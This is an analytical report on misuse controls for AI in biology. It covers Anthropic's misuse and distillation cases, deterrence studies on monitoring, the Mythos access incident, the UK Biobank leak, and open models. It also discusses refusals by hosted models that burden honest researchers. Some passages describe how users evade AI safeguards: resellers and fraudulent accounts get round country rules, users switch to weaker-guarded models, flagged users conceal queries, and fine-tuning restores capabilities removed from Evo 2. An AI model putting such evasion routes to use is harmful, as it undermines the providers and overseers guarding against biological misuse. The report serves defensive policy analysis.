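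The most serious claim for biology is that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic says its own research found this even when the copied conversations contained little biology, because general reasoning helps with almost every task. The report gives no data from that research, so the size of the effect is unclear. If it is large, a company could block every dangerous biology question and still help someone else build a model that answers them.

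One of the distillation cases also provides unusually direct evidence that safeguards on one model can shift misuse to others. Zhipu wanted to copy Fable's cyber security skills but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards degraded its results. Anthropic saw Zhipu employees switch to the older Opus 4.6 and to a rival American company's best model, explicitly because they considered the safeguards on those models weaker.

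### Blocked, interrupted or found afterwards

The table sorts the main cases by what the control achieved. A case counts as interrupted if Anthropic acted while the project still needed substantial help, and as found afterwards if the user already had most of what they wanted. Some placements are uncertain because Anthropic's account is brief.

| Case | Effect | What the user had received |
|---|---|---|
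| Chikungunya grant application | Blocked | Nothing from Claude for the application, but later help with editing related research |
| Bird flu experiments | Interrupted | Several weeks of planning and analysis from weak models |
| Orthopoxvirus grant application | Found afterwards | A complete draft |
| Venom atlas | Found afterwards | The atlas and a working design system |
| Toxin redesign | Found afterwards, at least in part | Computer designs and progress reports |
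| Yemeni missile software | Partly blocked, then found afterwards | Software for a rocket test and tools that work offline |
| Russian drone swarm | Interrupted | Code tested on real hardware |
| Zhipu's copying of Fable's cyber skills | Blocked, then displaced | Degraded results from Fable, followed by access to weaker-guarded models |

Only one of the five biology projects had a whole request blocked, and that project continued. The bans in the other four came after Claude had helped. These cases don't measure how well the controls work, because a report on notable cases would probably leave out ordinary successes for the classifier, such as a novice who asks one dangerous question, is refused and gives up.

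Most importantly, the sample contains no undetected misuse. All five biology cases involved evading the country rules, and Anthropic gave this evasion as the reason for at least two of the bans. Someone doing similar work from Boston under their own name would not have triggered one of the most useful warning signs. The sample therefore probably contains too many foreign state laboratories and too few domestic insiders.

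None of the five biology cases involved Fable 5, but that is not strong evidence for the model's safeguards. Anthropic discovered or acted on four of them in May, before Fable 5 existed, and the model was on public sale for only about nine weeks of the nine months the report covers.

Anthropic could estimate how many cases it misses by comparing two detection methods. Suppose location checks found 20 sensitive projects, a content review found 15, and 10 appeared on both lists. The content review would have caught half of the projects that the location checks found. If it also caught half of all projects, there would be about 30. The two methods together found 25, so about five would have escaped both. The true number would probably be higher, because people who hide their location well are likely to be careful about what they write too. Even so, this minimum estimate would be more informative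 than another list of cases Anthropic caught.

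## Whether being identified and watched deters misuse

Every case in the previous section involved someone who attempted misuse, so evidence about people whom monitoring deters has to come from elsewhere. Criminologists have studied deterrence for decades, and several experiments have tested how people behave when shown a message that someone is watching.

### What the chance of being caught depends on

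*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a guide from the US National Institute of Justice, describes deterrence as a theory of choice in which people weigh a crime's benefits against its drawbacks. In the simplest version, a person refrains if p × C is greater than G, where p is the chance of being caught, C is what they would lose if caught, and G is what they expect to gain.

The chance p that someone misusing a hosted AI model is caught depends on whether the provider can identify them, whether a classifier or reviewer flags the activity, and whether someone acts on the flag. If the chances of these steps are 90%, 50% and 30%, each assuming the previous step succeeded, then p is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 13.5%. A person would then refrain only if the penalty for being caught were more than about 7.4 times what they expected to gain. These figures and the variations in the table are illustrative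 and do not describe any real provider.

| Change | Identifiable | Flagged | Acted on | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 50% | 30% | 13.5% |
| Perfect identity checks | 100% | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| A better classifier | 90% | 80% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Action on more of the flags | 90% | 50% | 80% | 36% |

Perfect identity checks add very little here, because identification was already the strongest of the three steps. They do raise C, however, because a named scientist who gets caught could lose a job and a reputation rather than just an account.

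Deterrence depends on how likely a person thinks they are to be caught. A provider that logs everything without telling users may catch many people, but it will deter only those who suspect it is watching.

### Why certainty matters more than severity

In this model, doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the punishment. Durlauf and Nagin multiply the two to get the expected sentence, which they use to work out what mix a government should choose.

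The certainty of getting caught seems to deter real offenders more than the severity of the punishment. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached this conclusion in a 2013 review and again in a later chapter called *Deterrence*. Of five imprisonment studies he finds convincing, three found no deterrent effect from harsher penalties. For example, Richmond, Virginia, sent gun offenders with criminal records to federal court, where sentences were far longer, and this had no apparent effect on gun killings. In Florida, offending barely changed when people turned 18 and began to face adult punishment. California's "three strikes" law did somewhat better, with arrest rates about 20% lower among people whose next serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison than among similar people with one fewer strike.

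Nagin's explanation is that an arrest has consequences of its own, however short the sentence. Friends and family disapprove, and the person may lose their standing or their job. These informal consequences can be much more severe than the official penalty.

The certainty of being caught deters people only if something unpleasant follows. In the remaining study, a randomised trial, courts got people to pay overdue fines by making a short jail stay imminent and very likely if they didn't. Tyler (2024) also ranks likelihood first, speed of punishment second and severity last. Nagin is less sure about speed, because even in theory it could increase or reduce deterrence.

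An AI provider can't imprison anyone, but it can make detection more likely, which seems to matter more than harsh punishment. However, its usual penalty, a ban, has little effect on anyone who can open another account, such as the reseller who returned within days of being banned. Telling a scientist's employer would be a much heavier penalty, unless the employer had asked for the work.

People also adjust their estimates of the risk of punishment according to whether they have got away with offending before, and experienced offenders think the risk is lower than novices do, according to passages from Nagin's review on the blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022). Each unnoticed misuse therefore weakens deterrence for the next one.

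### Hospital staff who opened patients' records

The closest parallel to a trusted access programme is a trial with hospital staff, who had verified identities, legitimate logins and jobs they could lose. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees of a large academic medical centre whom its monitoring system flagged for opening patients' electronic records without authority between January and July 2018. On the night they were flagged, 219 of them received an email saying that the centre had identified them as opening a record for no known work purpose and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

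Only 4 of the 219 people who got the email (2%) committed another violation during the trial, compared with 90 of the 225 who did not (40%). The group without emails committed 326 further violations, 313 of them involving the same patient as before. The centre postponed all discipline until the trial was over, so the email had this effect before anyone in either group was punished.

The control group's result is just as relevant to AI companies. The same system recorded everything these 225 people did, but nobody told them about the monitoring, and 40% of them carried on. The monitoring detected the violations but didn't prevent them.

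The paper's title calls the trial nonrandomized, but the team writes that it picked the recipients at random, and MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, the registry entry, calls the trial randomized. The paragraph on statistics describes a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which seems to belong to a different study. Protenus, Culbertson's employer, was the lead sponsor. The difference between 2% and 40% is too large for chance to explain, but someone independent should repeat the trial.

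The study also has limits as evidence about AI. Everyone in it had already broken the rule once, so it does not show whether monitoring prevents a first violation. The email may have worked partly by reminding people of the rule. And a patient's record usually sits in one hospital's system, so a nosy employee who gives up has few other places to look, while someone who gives up on one chatbot can try another.

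More monitoring may not always help. In a survey at one medical centre in Taiwan, *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* found that the more monitoring employees perceived, the less the certainty of punishment affected their intention to follow the rules. This is weak evidence, because the survey measured intentions in a convenience sample. The result may only mean that the certainty of punishment adds little deterrence for people who already feel closely watched.

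### Warning banners for computer intruders

Intruders who break into computers are much harder to deter. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up decoy computers for intruders to break into. After a break-in, some of the computers, chosen at random, displayed a banner warning that unauthorised use could lead to prosecution, that the system recorded all activity, and that the police might receive the evidence.

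The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502. The banner shortened intruders' visits, but it did not make them leave at once or break in less often. *Study finds that warning banners deter hackers*, published by START, a research centre that helped fund the work, reports that the banner raised by more than 20% the probability that an intruder would end a session sooner. Maimon argued there that an intruder can do much less damage in five minutes than in ten. That is true of some attacks, but an intruder who knows what to look for may not need ten minutes.

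Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system*, tested the effect of being told about monitoring separately from the effect of being monitored. They randomly assigned 660 decoy computers to show a surveillance banner, run surveillance software, do both or do neither. Overall, the banner had no significant effect on whether intruders typed commands during their first visit or whether they came back. Some narrower comparisons favoured the banner. ExecutiveGov reports that among intruders who typed nothing on their first visit, nearly 50% of those who had not seen a banner typed commands on their second, compared with 38% of those who had. Wilson and colleagues claim only "modest support" for deterrence, which seems right, because comparing enough subgroups will usually produce a difference in one of them by chance.

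CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime prevention programmes, rated warning banners "Ineffective" after reviewing both papers and a 2017 study. The 2017 study found that banners had no effect on how intruders explored a system or changed its files. It used 502 computers, as did Maimon's larger experiment, so it may be a second analysis of that experiment and not fully independent evidence.

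Results were even worse at a Chinese university, where Howell, Maimon and colleagues (2017) analysed 478 intrusions on decoy computers for *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages*. Intruders saw a moral appeal, a legal threat, a vague threat or no message. The team expected threats to make intruders check sooner whether anyone else was on the system. Only one of 36 comparisons was statistically significant, fewer than the roughly two expected by chance. An earlier analysis of the same data, by one of the team, had found that the moral appeal reduced activity while both threats increased it. Howell and colleagues suggest that some intruders couldn't read the message.

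The model explains much of the contrast with the hospital. The hospital employees knew their employer had their names. An intruder who reads that a system records all activity may believe it and still think they will never be identified. If the chance of being identified is close to zero, good detection adds almost nothing to p.

### Warnings to people seeking illegal material

In Australia, Prichard and colleagues tested warnings on people who had not yet done anything wrong. They ran a men's fitness website that carried an advertisement for a fake pornography site. People who clicked the advertisement either went straight to the fake site's front page or saw a warning first, and the researchers counted how many then tried to enter.

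Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, advertised "barely legal" pornography as a lawful stand-in for child sexual abuse material. Two of their four warnings were about harm to viewers or victims, and the other two said that police could trace the user's internet address or that the material might be illegal. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, used a fake site that offered free access to men who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The warning said that sharing such images of people who look under 18 is a crime. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, compared a deterrent warning with therapeutic ones.

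| Experiment | Participants | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 419 | 73% | 48–62%, depending on the message |
| 2022 | 528 | 60% | 43% with text, 38% with text and animation |
| 2024 | 474 | About three-quarters | 35–47%, depending on the message |

These effects are large for one screen of text, and the pattern repeats across two quite different fake sites. But the 2024 result may not be a separate confirmation, because the two papers may share a control group. The 2024 odds ratios imply that 73% of a control group of 100 tried to enter, the same as in 2021.

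It is less clear that fear of being caught produced the effect. The control groups saw no extra page, so some people who turned back after a warning may have done so only because a page interrupted them. In the 2021 experiment, 27% of people turned back without a warning, 38% after the least effective warning, and about half after the warnings about tracing and illegality. On these figures, fear of the law accounts for at most roughly half of the effect. The 2024 experiment supports this, because therapeutic messages, which contained no threats, also worked well.

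A warning also has to be believable. The 2022 paper describes earlier research in which adolescents rated the message "police may be called" as less effective than adults did, possibly because the adolescents understood the technology better. Many people who would try to misuse a scientific AI system also understand technology well.

Prichard and colleagues did not follow the people who turned back, so nobody knows how many went looking for something similar elsewhere.

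### Lawful readers who look away

A warning can also deter people who are doing nothing wrong. In June 2013, Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet use on a large scale. Nobody warned users individually, but millions of people learned at about the same time that someone might be watching what they read.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied views of 48 Wikipedia articles that matched a US government list of terrorism-related terms, including "dirty bomb" and "nuclear enrichment". He fitted one trend line to their monthly views before June 2013 and another to the views afterwards, then measured the gap between the lines at that point. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in a Wikipedia community newspaper, reports an immediate drop of over 30%. Penney also found that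 the trend itself changed, which he took as evidence of a lasting effect. According to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by his research institute, views fell further for the topics that survey respondents considered most sensitive, as one would expect if surveillance caused the drop.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) studied Google searches in eleven countries for 282 terms that independent raters had judged for sensitivity. Searches for sensitive terms fell by 5%, according to The Signpost. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker explained that people in the ten countries outside the United States searched less for both "anthrax" and "eating disorder". No government would investigate someone for looking up an eating disorder, so the surveillance seems to have deterred searches well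 beyond those it was meant to find.

Researchers and courts have long doubted claims that surveillance changes what people say or do. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed such fears as "too speculative". Penney quotes the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who pointed out that nobody can know for certain what people would have said or done without the surveillance. Others expected any effect to fade as people got used to being watched.

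Penney also counted only views from desktop computers while readers were moving to mobile phones, which The Signpost notes would have lowered the later averages anyway. This gradual move could explain part of the change in trend, but it can't easily explain a sudden drop in one month, and Penney also compared the sensitive articles with Wikipedia as a whole. His evidence for an immediate effect is therefore stronger than his evidence for a lasting one. He had only 32 months of data, and wars in the news disturbed the figures. The Google study covers more countries, but Penney argues that Wikipedia publishes more detailed traffic data than Google does. The two studies found effects in the same direction but of very different sizes, so I would trust the direction more than either percentage.

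Neither study identifies who stopped reading. Almost everyone who looks up anthrax has a lawful reason, so almost all of the lost searches were probably lawful too. The same would be true of an AI service. In the earlier example, 20,000 of the million users are life scientists and 10 are malicious. An announcement about monitoring could deter five of the malicious users but also make 5% of the scientists, or 1,000 people, avoid sensitive questions. That might still be worthwhile if one of the five could have caused an epidemic, but a provider that counted only the drop in flagged queries would not notice the effect on scientists.

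### Who resembles the people in these studies

A student who asks a chatbot about toxins out of curiosity is much like the visitors to the fitness website. The student has little to gain and may soon lose interest, so a reminder that the account is in their own name could easily be enough to deter them. A laboratory employee who has a verified account and is tempted to use it outside the approved project is more like the hospital staff. The evidence suggests that a clear notice would help deter both, and that a prompt personal message after the first flag might help more.

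By contrast, a determined group expects to gain a great deal, has probably already invested time and money, and may have evaded other controls. The banner experiments are a better guide to how such people behave, but according to START, Maimon did not think even those results applied to government and financial networks, because they attract more sophisticated intruders.

The model breaks down in another way for a state laboratory. The informal penalties that Nagin emphasises come from people who disapprove, but the scientists' superiors may have commissioned the work, and their own government is unlikely to arrest them. C may then be little more than the price of a new account, so even a very high chance of detection would produce a small expected penalty.

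For someone who does not care about punishment, C is zero, so p × C is zero however good the monitoring is. Being caught early would still stop their plan, so the provider has a reason to detect them. But with the illustrative 13.5% chance of being caught, they would keep 86.5% of whatever chance of success they had before, which gives them little reason to give up.

Deterrence is therefore likely to be weakest against the people who could do the most harm. But a notice that stops many curious users from asking dangerous questions could still help, because reviewers would have fewer flags to examine and more time for the serious ones.

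### What a fall in flagged queries means

Suppose a provider announces that it monitors biology questions, and flagged queries drop from 1,000 a month to 600. The drop would not by itself show that monitoring had deterred 40% of misuse, because the 400 missing queries could have disappeared for three reasons.

| Explanation | What users did | What else the provider should see |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Gave up the misuse | Their harmless use continues, and random checks of conversations find less misuse |
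| Concealment | Carried on in ways the classifier misses | Random checks find about as much misuse as before |
| Departure | Moved to another account or service | Accounts go quiet, and misuse rises elsewhere |

If the number of flagged queries fell by 400 because 100 stopped, 150 continued undetected and 150 moved to other services, deterrence would explain only a quarter of the drop. Some of the 400 may also have been legitimate queries that were flagged by mistake, from biologists who now ask less.

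Criminologists use the term "restrictive deterrence" for when offenders commit fewer crimes or change their methods to reduce the risk of punishment, but don't stop. Howell and colleagues cite studies of drug dealers and car thieves who did this. For an AI provider, this could be worse than no deterrence, because users who become more careful are harder to catch.

Displacement can still limit misuse, because a weaker model gives less help and switching takes time. How much it does so depends on how good the alternatives are. Zhipu, for example, could switch to a rival company's strong model, and anyone can use an open-weight one. A provider can't measure displacement from its own logs, because they don't record what users do after they leave. Tucker had the same problem with Google's data, which didn't record whether people had switched to a search engine outside the United States.

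### A test with AI users

None of the experiments above measured deterrence among users of AI systems, so the case for it rests on analogy. A large provider could test it directly by monitoring all accounts in the same way and keeping every safeguard on, while randomly varying what it tells users about the monitoring.

One group in the test would see only the usual terms of service. A second would see a neutral notice, to separate the effect of being interrupted from the fear of being caught. A third would see a notice of the same length stating plainly that the provider knows who holds the account, looks for dangerous biology and may report it. Users at the same laboratory should all be in the same group, because they might tell each other what they saw.

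The provider would then count flagged queries in each group. To detect concealment, reviewers who don't know which group an account belongs to would read a random sample of conversations, including unflagged ones. To estimate departures, the provider would check how many accounts became inactive. It could also ask competitors to compare banned or flagged users in a form that protects their identities. It would also measure how many ordinary biology questions each group asked, since a 5% drop in those would be a real drawback of the notice.

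A separate trial could copy the hospital's approach more closely. After a first flag, the provider would send a personal message to a random half of the users who would normally receive none, then compare how many in each half were flagged again. The message should not reveal which question caused the flag, because that would help people avoid the classifier. If 40% of users were normally flagged again and the message cut this to 30%, about 360 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

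Testing the general notice would require a bigger trial, because most accounts never get flagged. Detecting a fall in the share of accounts flagged from 0.5% to 0.4% would take roughly 70,000 accounts in each group, which a large provider could easily manage.

Even that trial would mostly measure the effect on curious and careless users. If ten users in a million are malicious, each group of 70,000 would contain fewer than one on average. To show that a notice halved their number, the provider would need nearly five million accounts in each group and a way to recognise every malicious user, including those who had learned to hide.

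## How access escapes the controls: approved users, stolen accounts and open models

Even if a provider vets every applicant and screens every query, its model or data may still reach people it never approved. An approved user or a supplier can give someone else access, a reseller can open accounts under false names, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without monitoring.

### A supplier's access to Claude Mythos Preview

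In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks, and offered it only to a limited number of companies. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the story.

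The group got in partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web reported that the company had so far found no evidence that its own systems were affected.

Checks on customers could not have prevented this, because the group did not come in as a customer. Monitoring apparently didn't stop it either. The group used the model regularly, reportedly not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April. The harmless use may be part of the reason, because a safety classifier flags dangerous requests and can't tell an intruder's ordinary request from a customer's. To catch the intruder, a provider has to check connected users against a list of approved ones.

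The public learned of the incident from journalists. The April reports don't establish when Anthropic first knew or what it changed at the supplier.

A restricted biology model could be exposed in the same way, because contractors, cloud companies and outside testers may all have access to it. The provider could give each supplier access only to the models it needs for its work, and end that access when the work is finished. To find this weakness, a tester would have to start from a contractor's account and see what it could reach, because tests with false applicants would miss it.

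### UK Biobank's approved researchers

UK Biobank is the closest thing to a large test of vetted scientific access. The charity holds genetic and health data on 500,000 British volunteers, and more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used it, according to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*. UK Biobank checks the researchers, approves each project and requires their institutions to sign a contract that forbids sharing the data. Researchers receive the data without names, addresses or other direct identifiers.

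On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned the charity UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank (2026) published its investigation in June. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank or seemed relevant. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public. Three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of those advertised data on all 500,000 participants.

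UK Biobank traced two of the three listings to people it had never approved. At the Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate had used the login of a colleague registered on the project. At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The third case is still unexplained because the evidence pointed to projects at different hospitals. These findings rely heavily on what the hospitals and lead researchers told UK Biobank, which had little opportunity to verify it.

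In the UK Biobank incident, the hospitals had approval but the two people involved did not, and exporting the data broke the contract. Ian Murray, the UK's technology minister, was therefore only half right to call it "a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organization", as quoted in TechRadar's *Health data from UK Biobank spotted for sale in China*.

Several controls failed. The login identified only the account, so it couldn't show who was using it. Since 2024 UK Biobank had required most researchers to work on a secure online platform and had blocked downloads of participants' data, but researchers could still export their results. Nobody checked whether those files contained only results. UK Biobank also had tools for finding exposed data online, but none raised an alert about the listings. An independent expert concluded that the charity might never have known about the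 sales without the tip-off. The charity later obtained audit logs going back to mid-2024, but warned that they might be incomplete.

Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. UK Biobank banned the hospitals it had linked to the three listings and closed the platform to everyone on 23 April. It planned to reopen the platform in stages from September, according to *UKB-RAP*, its notice to researchers. Around the start of November, SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reported that the platform was still closed to more than 20,000 researchers. On 13 November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the phased reopening would come with more thorough vetting of researchers and institutions, more active monitoring and stronger penalties.

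The most important change is a check on every file that leaves the platform. This directly addresses the failure in April, because the check should catch participants' data whoever is logged in. Staff will do it by hand at first, with limited capacity. UK Biobank estimates that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and it hopes to automate the check by early 2027.

UK Biobank is also introducing two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. This makes a stolen password much less useful, but does little to stop a researcher from willingly helping a colleague log in. The published findings don't show whether the two account holders had willingly helped someone log in.

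### Copies that nobody can recall

Before 2024, UK Biobank routinely let approved researchers download data to their own computers, on condition that they delete it when the project ended. About 700 institutions whose contracts have expired have not confirmed deleting it. Many may have only neglected the paperwork, but UK Biobank can't tell which ones still have the data.

Researchers have also published data by accident, usually while sharing their code. UK Biobank has issued at least 80 legal takedown notices to the code-sharing site GitHub. In March 2026 The Guardian found that one exposed file contained hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. A reporter used a few personal details to find a volunteer's records, with the volunteer's consent. Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive,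 replied that there was no evidence of anyone being identified against their will.

For data on dangerous pathogens, the main worry would be that a leaked file could help someone train a model, even if it contained no patient information. A takedown notice would remove the public copy but not copies people had already saved.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the April incident to argue that oversight must continue after approval, and that audit logs should be tied to an institution's responsibility for what happens to the data. UK Biobank's experience supports this, but it also shows that continued oversight can be misdirected. The charity reviewed researchers' publications and searched for exposed data, but nobody checked the files leaving the platform.

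The three listings are a minimum, because UK Biobank learned of them through a tip-off, though they are few compared with the thousands of projects it has approved. With so many users, even a very low rate of misuse would produce leaks. If each of 20,000 approved researchers had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of passing data on, UK Biobank could expect an average of two leaks a year, and the chance of at least one would be 86%. With 200 researchers, that chance would be 2%. A custodian of dangerous data may therefore reduce the risk more by admitting fewer people than by vetting each person better.

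Someone who borrows a login to a hosted model can collect answers only until the provider closes the account, whereas someone who copies a dataset or a model's weights keeps them. UK Biobank's record is therefore stronger evidence against letting vetted users download dangerous models, as NTI's framework would allow, than against giving them hosted access.

### The anthrax letters and staff vetting

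The people in the UK Biobank cases used someone else's approval, which a trusted insider doesn't need to do. Chan and colleagues identify insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring.

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to US news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI came to focus on Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had long worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone. No court tested that conclusion, and a National Academy of Sciences panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

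If the Justice Department was right, the attacker would have passed every check that AI companies now make. He had a real name, a respected employer, relevant publications and a good reason to work with anthrax. Investigators identified him by comparing the genetics of the spores with laboratory samples and by studying records of who had been in the laboratory and when. This took years, so the records helped to attribute the attack but not to prevent harm.

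The United States has since tightened the vetting of laboratory staff. A 2002 law introduced the individual risk assessments that the Federal Select Agent Program now requires. These assessments check for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal record, which a previously law-abiding insider would not have. For the most dangerous agents, rules issued in 2012 also required laboratories to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and to keep assessing them afterwards.

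Continued assessment is better suited to this threat, because colleagues may notice a change that no database records. It is very hard to know how well such assessment works. Attacks by laboratory insiders are so rare that years without one would prove little, and a laboratory that reassigns a worrying employee never learns what that person would have done. AI companies have even less information, since they rarely meet their users. They would have to rely on the user's institution to notice a problem and tell them.

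### Fraudulent accounts in bulk

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by distillation. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic again made the attributions itself. The table compares its February figures with those in its September report.

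| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No comparable figure |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |

The companies got around Anthropic's country rules by using resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. If Anthropic had banned 95% of those accounts, more than 1,000 would have remained.

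Verification at sign-up was the control that failed. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited the routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. That should worry anyone designing access for scientists, which would also give a benefit to members of a particular group. A programme that accepts weak evidence of membership will attract people who want the benefit and can fake the evidence.

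Screening individual messages was of limited use. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which is unremarkable for a busy programmer, and many of the requests looked harmless. Anthropic discovered the campaigns by looking across accounts. It saw huge numbers of the same narrow kinds of request and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Technical details of the requests then helped it link the accounts to particular companies. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still copying. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

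Anthropic responded by building tools to detect coordinated accounts, strengthening verification on the three exploited routes and sharing technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. But the copying doesn't appear to have stopped, and well-organised companies were clearly still getting access. The volume attributed to Moonshot was almost seven times as high in the September report as in the February one, and DeepSeek's was about 80 times as high. Better detection could explain part of the increase, and the rates may not be comparable because the February report gives no dates for the campaigns.

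The February campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, not biology. Someone looking for help with a pathogen would also be harder to detect by query volume. A company needs millions of answers to train a model, while a person with one resold account may need only a few hundred, hidden among the reseller's other traffic.

Stronger verification should work better for a small trusted access programme than for ordinary accounts, because a reseller who can invent thousands of students would struggle to do the same with virology institutes that have working telephones and colleagues who can vouch for the applicant. The reseller could still rent out a genuine scientist's account. Accounts were shared in a similar way at the two Chinese hospitals, though without payment as far as anyone knows. A provider could look for accounts that several people seem to use, or whose questions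 don't fit the approved project.

### Biological models without safeguards

A person who downloads a model doesn't need an account. In the 2025 count mentioned earlier, the research organisation Epoch AI found that only 3% of biological AI models had any safeguards. In the same year, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published an index of biological tools. Chan and colleagues describe an analysis with the same results, which identified 1,107 tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many of these tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

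Of the 57 tools that the analysis assessed in detail, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. There was no correlation between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how freely people could get it, so developers do not seem to have been holding back the riskier tools. But a modest tendency to do so might not show up in so small a sample. Neither result covers tools released in 2026.

The best-documented failure of a safeguard on an open biological model involves Evo 2, whose developers had left human viruses out of its training data. Chan and colleagues report that after further training on data from 110 of these viruses, the model had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Researchers found the weakness by testing for it, and no known harm resulted, but the developers could not fix the copies that people had already downloaded.

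The extra training had modest results and did not produce a model that could design a dangerous virus. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. Leaving the data out still had some value, since anyone who wanted the missing ability had to collect data, pay for computing and know how to retrain the model. Researchers are also developing ways to lock a model's weights against this kind of retraining.

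### Why a general index can mislead about biology

Analysts often measure the gap between open and closed language models in months. They combine scores on many tests into one index and measure how long open models take to match a closed model's earlier score. A short gap is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show how far open models trail in hazardous biology.

Because an index averages over subjects, a developer that trains mainly for coding could nearly catch up on the index while staying well behind in virology. Removing hazardous biology from the training data could widen the gap in biology alone. That gap can shrink after release, because users can retrain an open model on biology, as the researchers did with Evo 2.

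Biology tests can also understate what closed models can do, because many of them refuse some of the questions. For example, refusals seem to explain the whole 15-point gap between GPT-Rosalind-6 and the public GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's biological risk test. Comparing an open model with Astra would therefore make the open model look closer to the frontier than it is.

Ordinary users, however, do face these refusals, and for them a weaker model that answers is more useful than a stronger one that declines. Four open-weight models answered the diagnostic question that Opus 5.5 refused, so open models already served the public better on that question. The idea that open models lag behind closed ones makes even less sense for specialised biological tools, because many of the best are open.

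### Whether hosted controls are still worth having

Controls on a hosted model do little except inconvenience honest scientists when a blocked user can download an open model that gives equally good help. For example, refusing to explain a routine laboratory method that any open model will explain provides very little protection.

Open models undermine access controls less when a task needs the most capable models, because companies host most of those themselves. The difference seems to matter to users, some of whom have taken trouble to reach hosted models despite having free alternatives. The life scientists in Anthropic's September report could have downloaded a free model, but they went through a reseller to reach Claude. Three AI companies allegedly did the same on a huge scale. Some of these users may have wanted better coding or writing, so their choices don't prove that Claude was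 much better at hazardous biology.

Even if open models eventually catch up, hosted controls also reduce risk in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that free access to a new model would raise the chance of a catastrophic attack by one percentage point a year, and that hosted controls would prevent 80% of that increase. The controls would avoid 0.4 percentage points of risk if an equivalent open model appeared after six months, and 0.8 if it took a year. The benefit could recur with each new generation of models.

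The time is more valuable if someone uses it. For example, DNA suppliers could improve their screening, which would also help against users of open models, since most of them would still need to obtain DNA. If a law requiring such screening were two years away, a six-month lead would help, but it would only cut the period without the law from 24 months to 18. DNA screening also has as much trouble with new designs as output screening does, and Chan and colleagues note that laboratories can increasingly make DNA on benchtop machines.

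Restricting new data before training could keep some capabilities out of open models too. But the proposed data tiers depend on approved researchers not passing the data on, and UK Biobank shows that this can fail even with contracts, vetting and a secure platform. One leaked copy could let someone train and release an open model, which no custodian could then withdraw. UK Biobank's investigators also warned that a model trained on participants' data might reproduce some of it, so a custodian has to control the trained models as well as the files.

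## What the controls cost legitimate researchers

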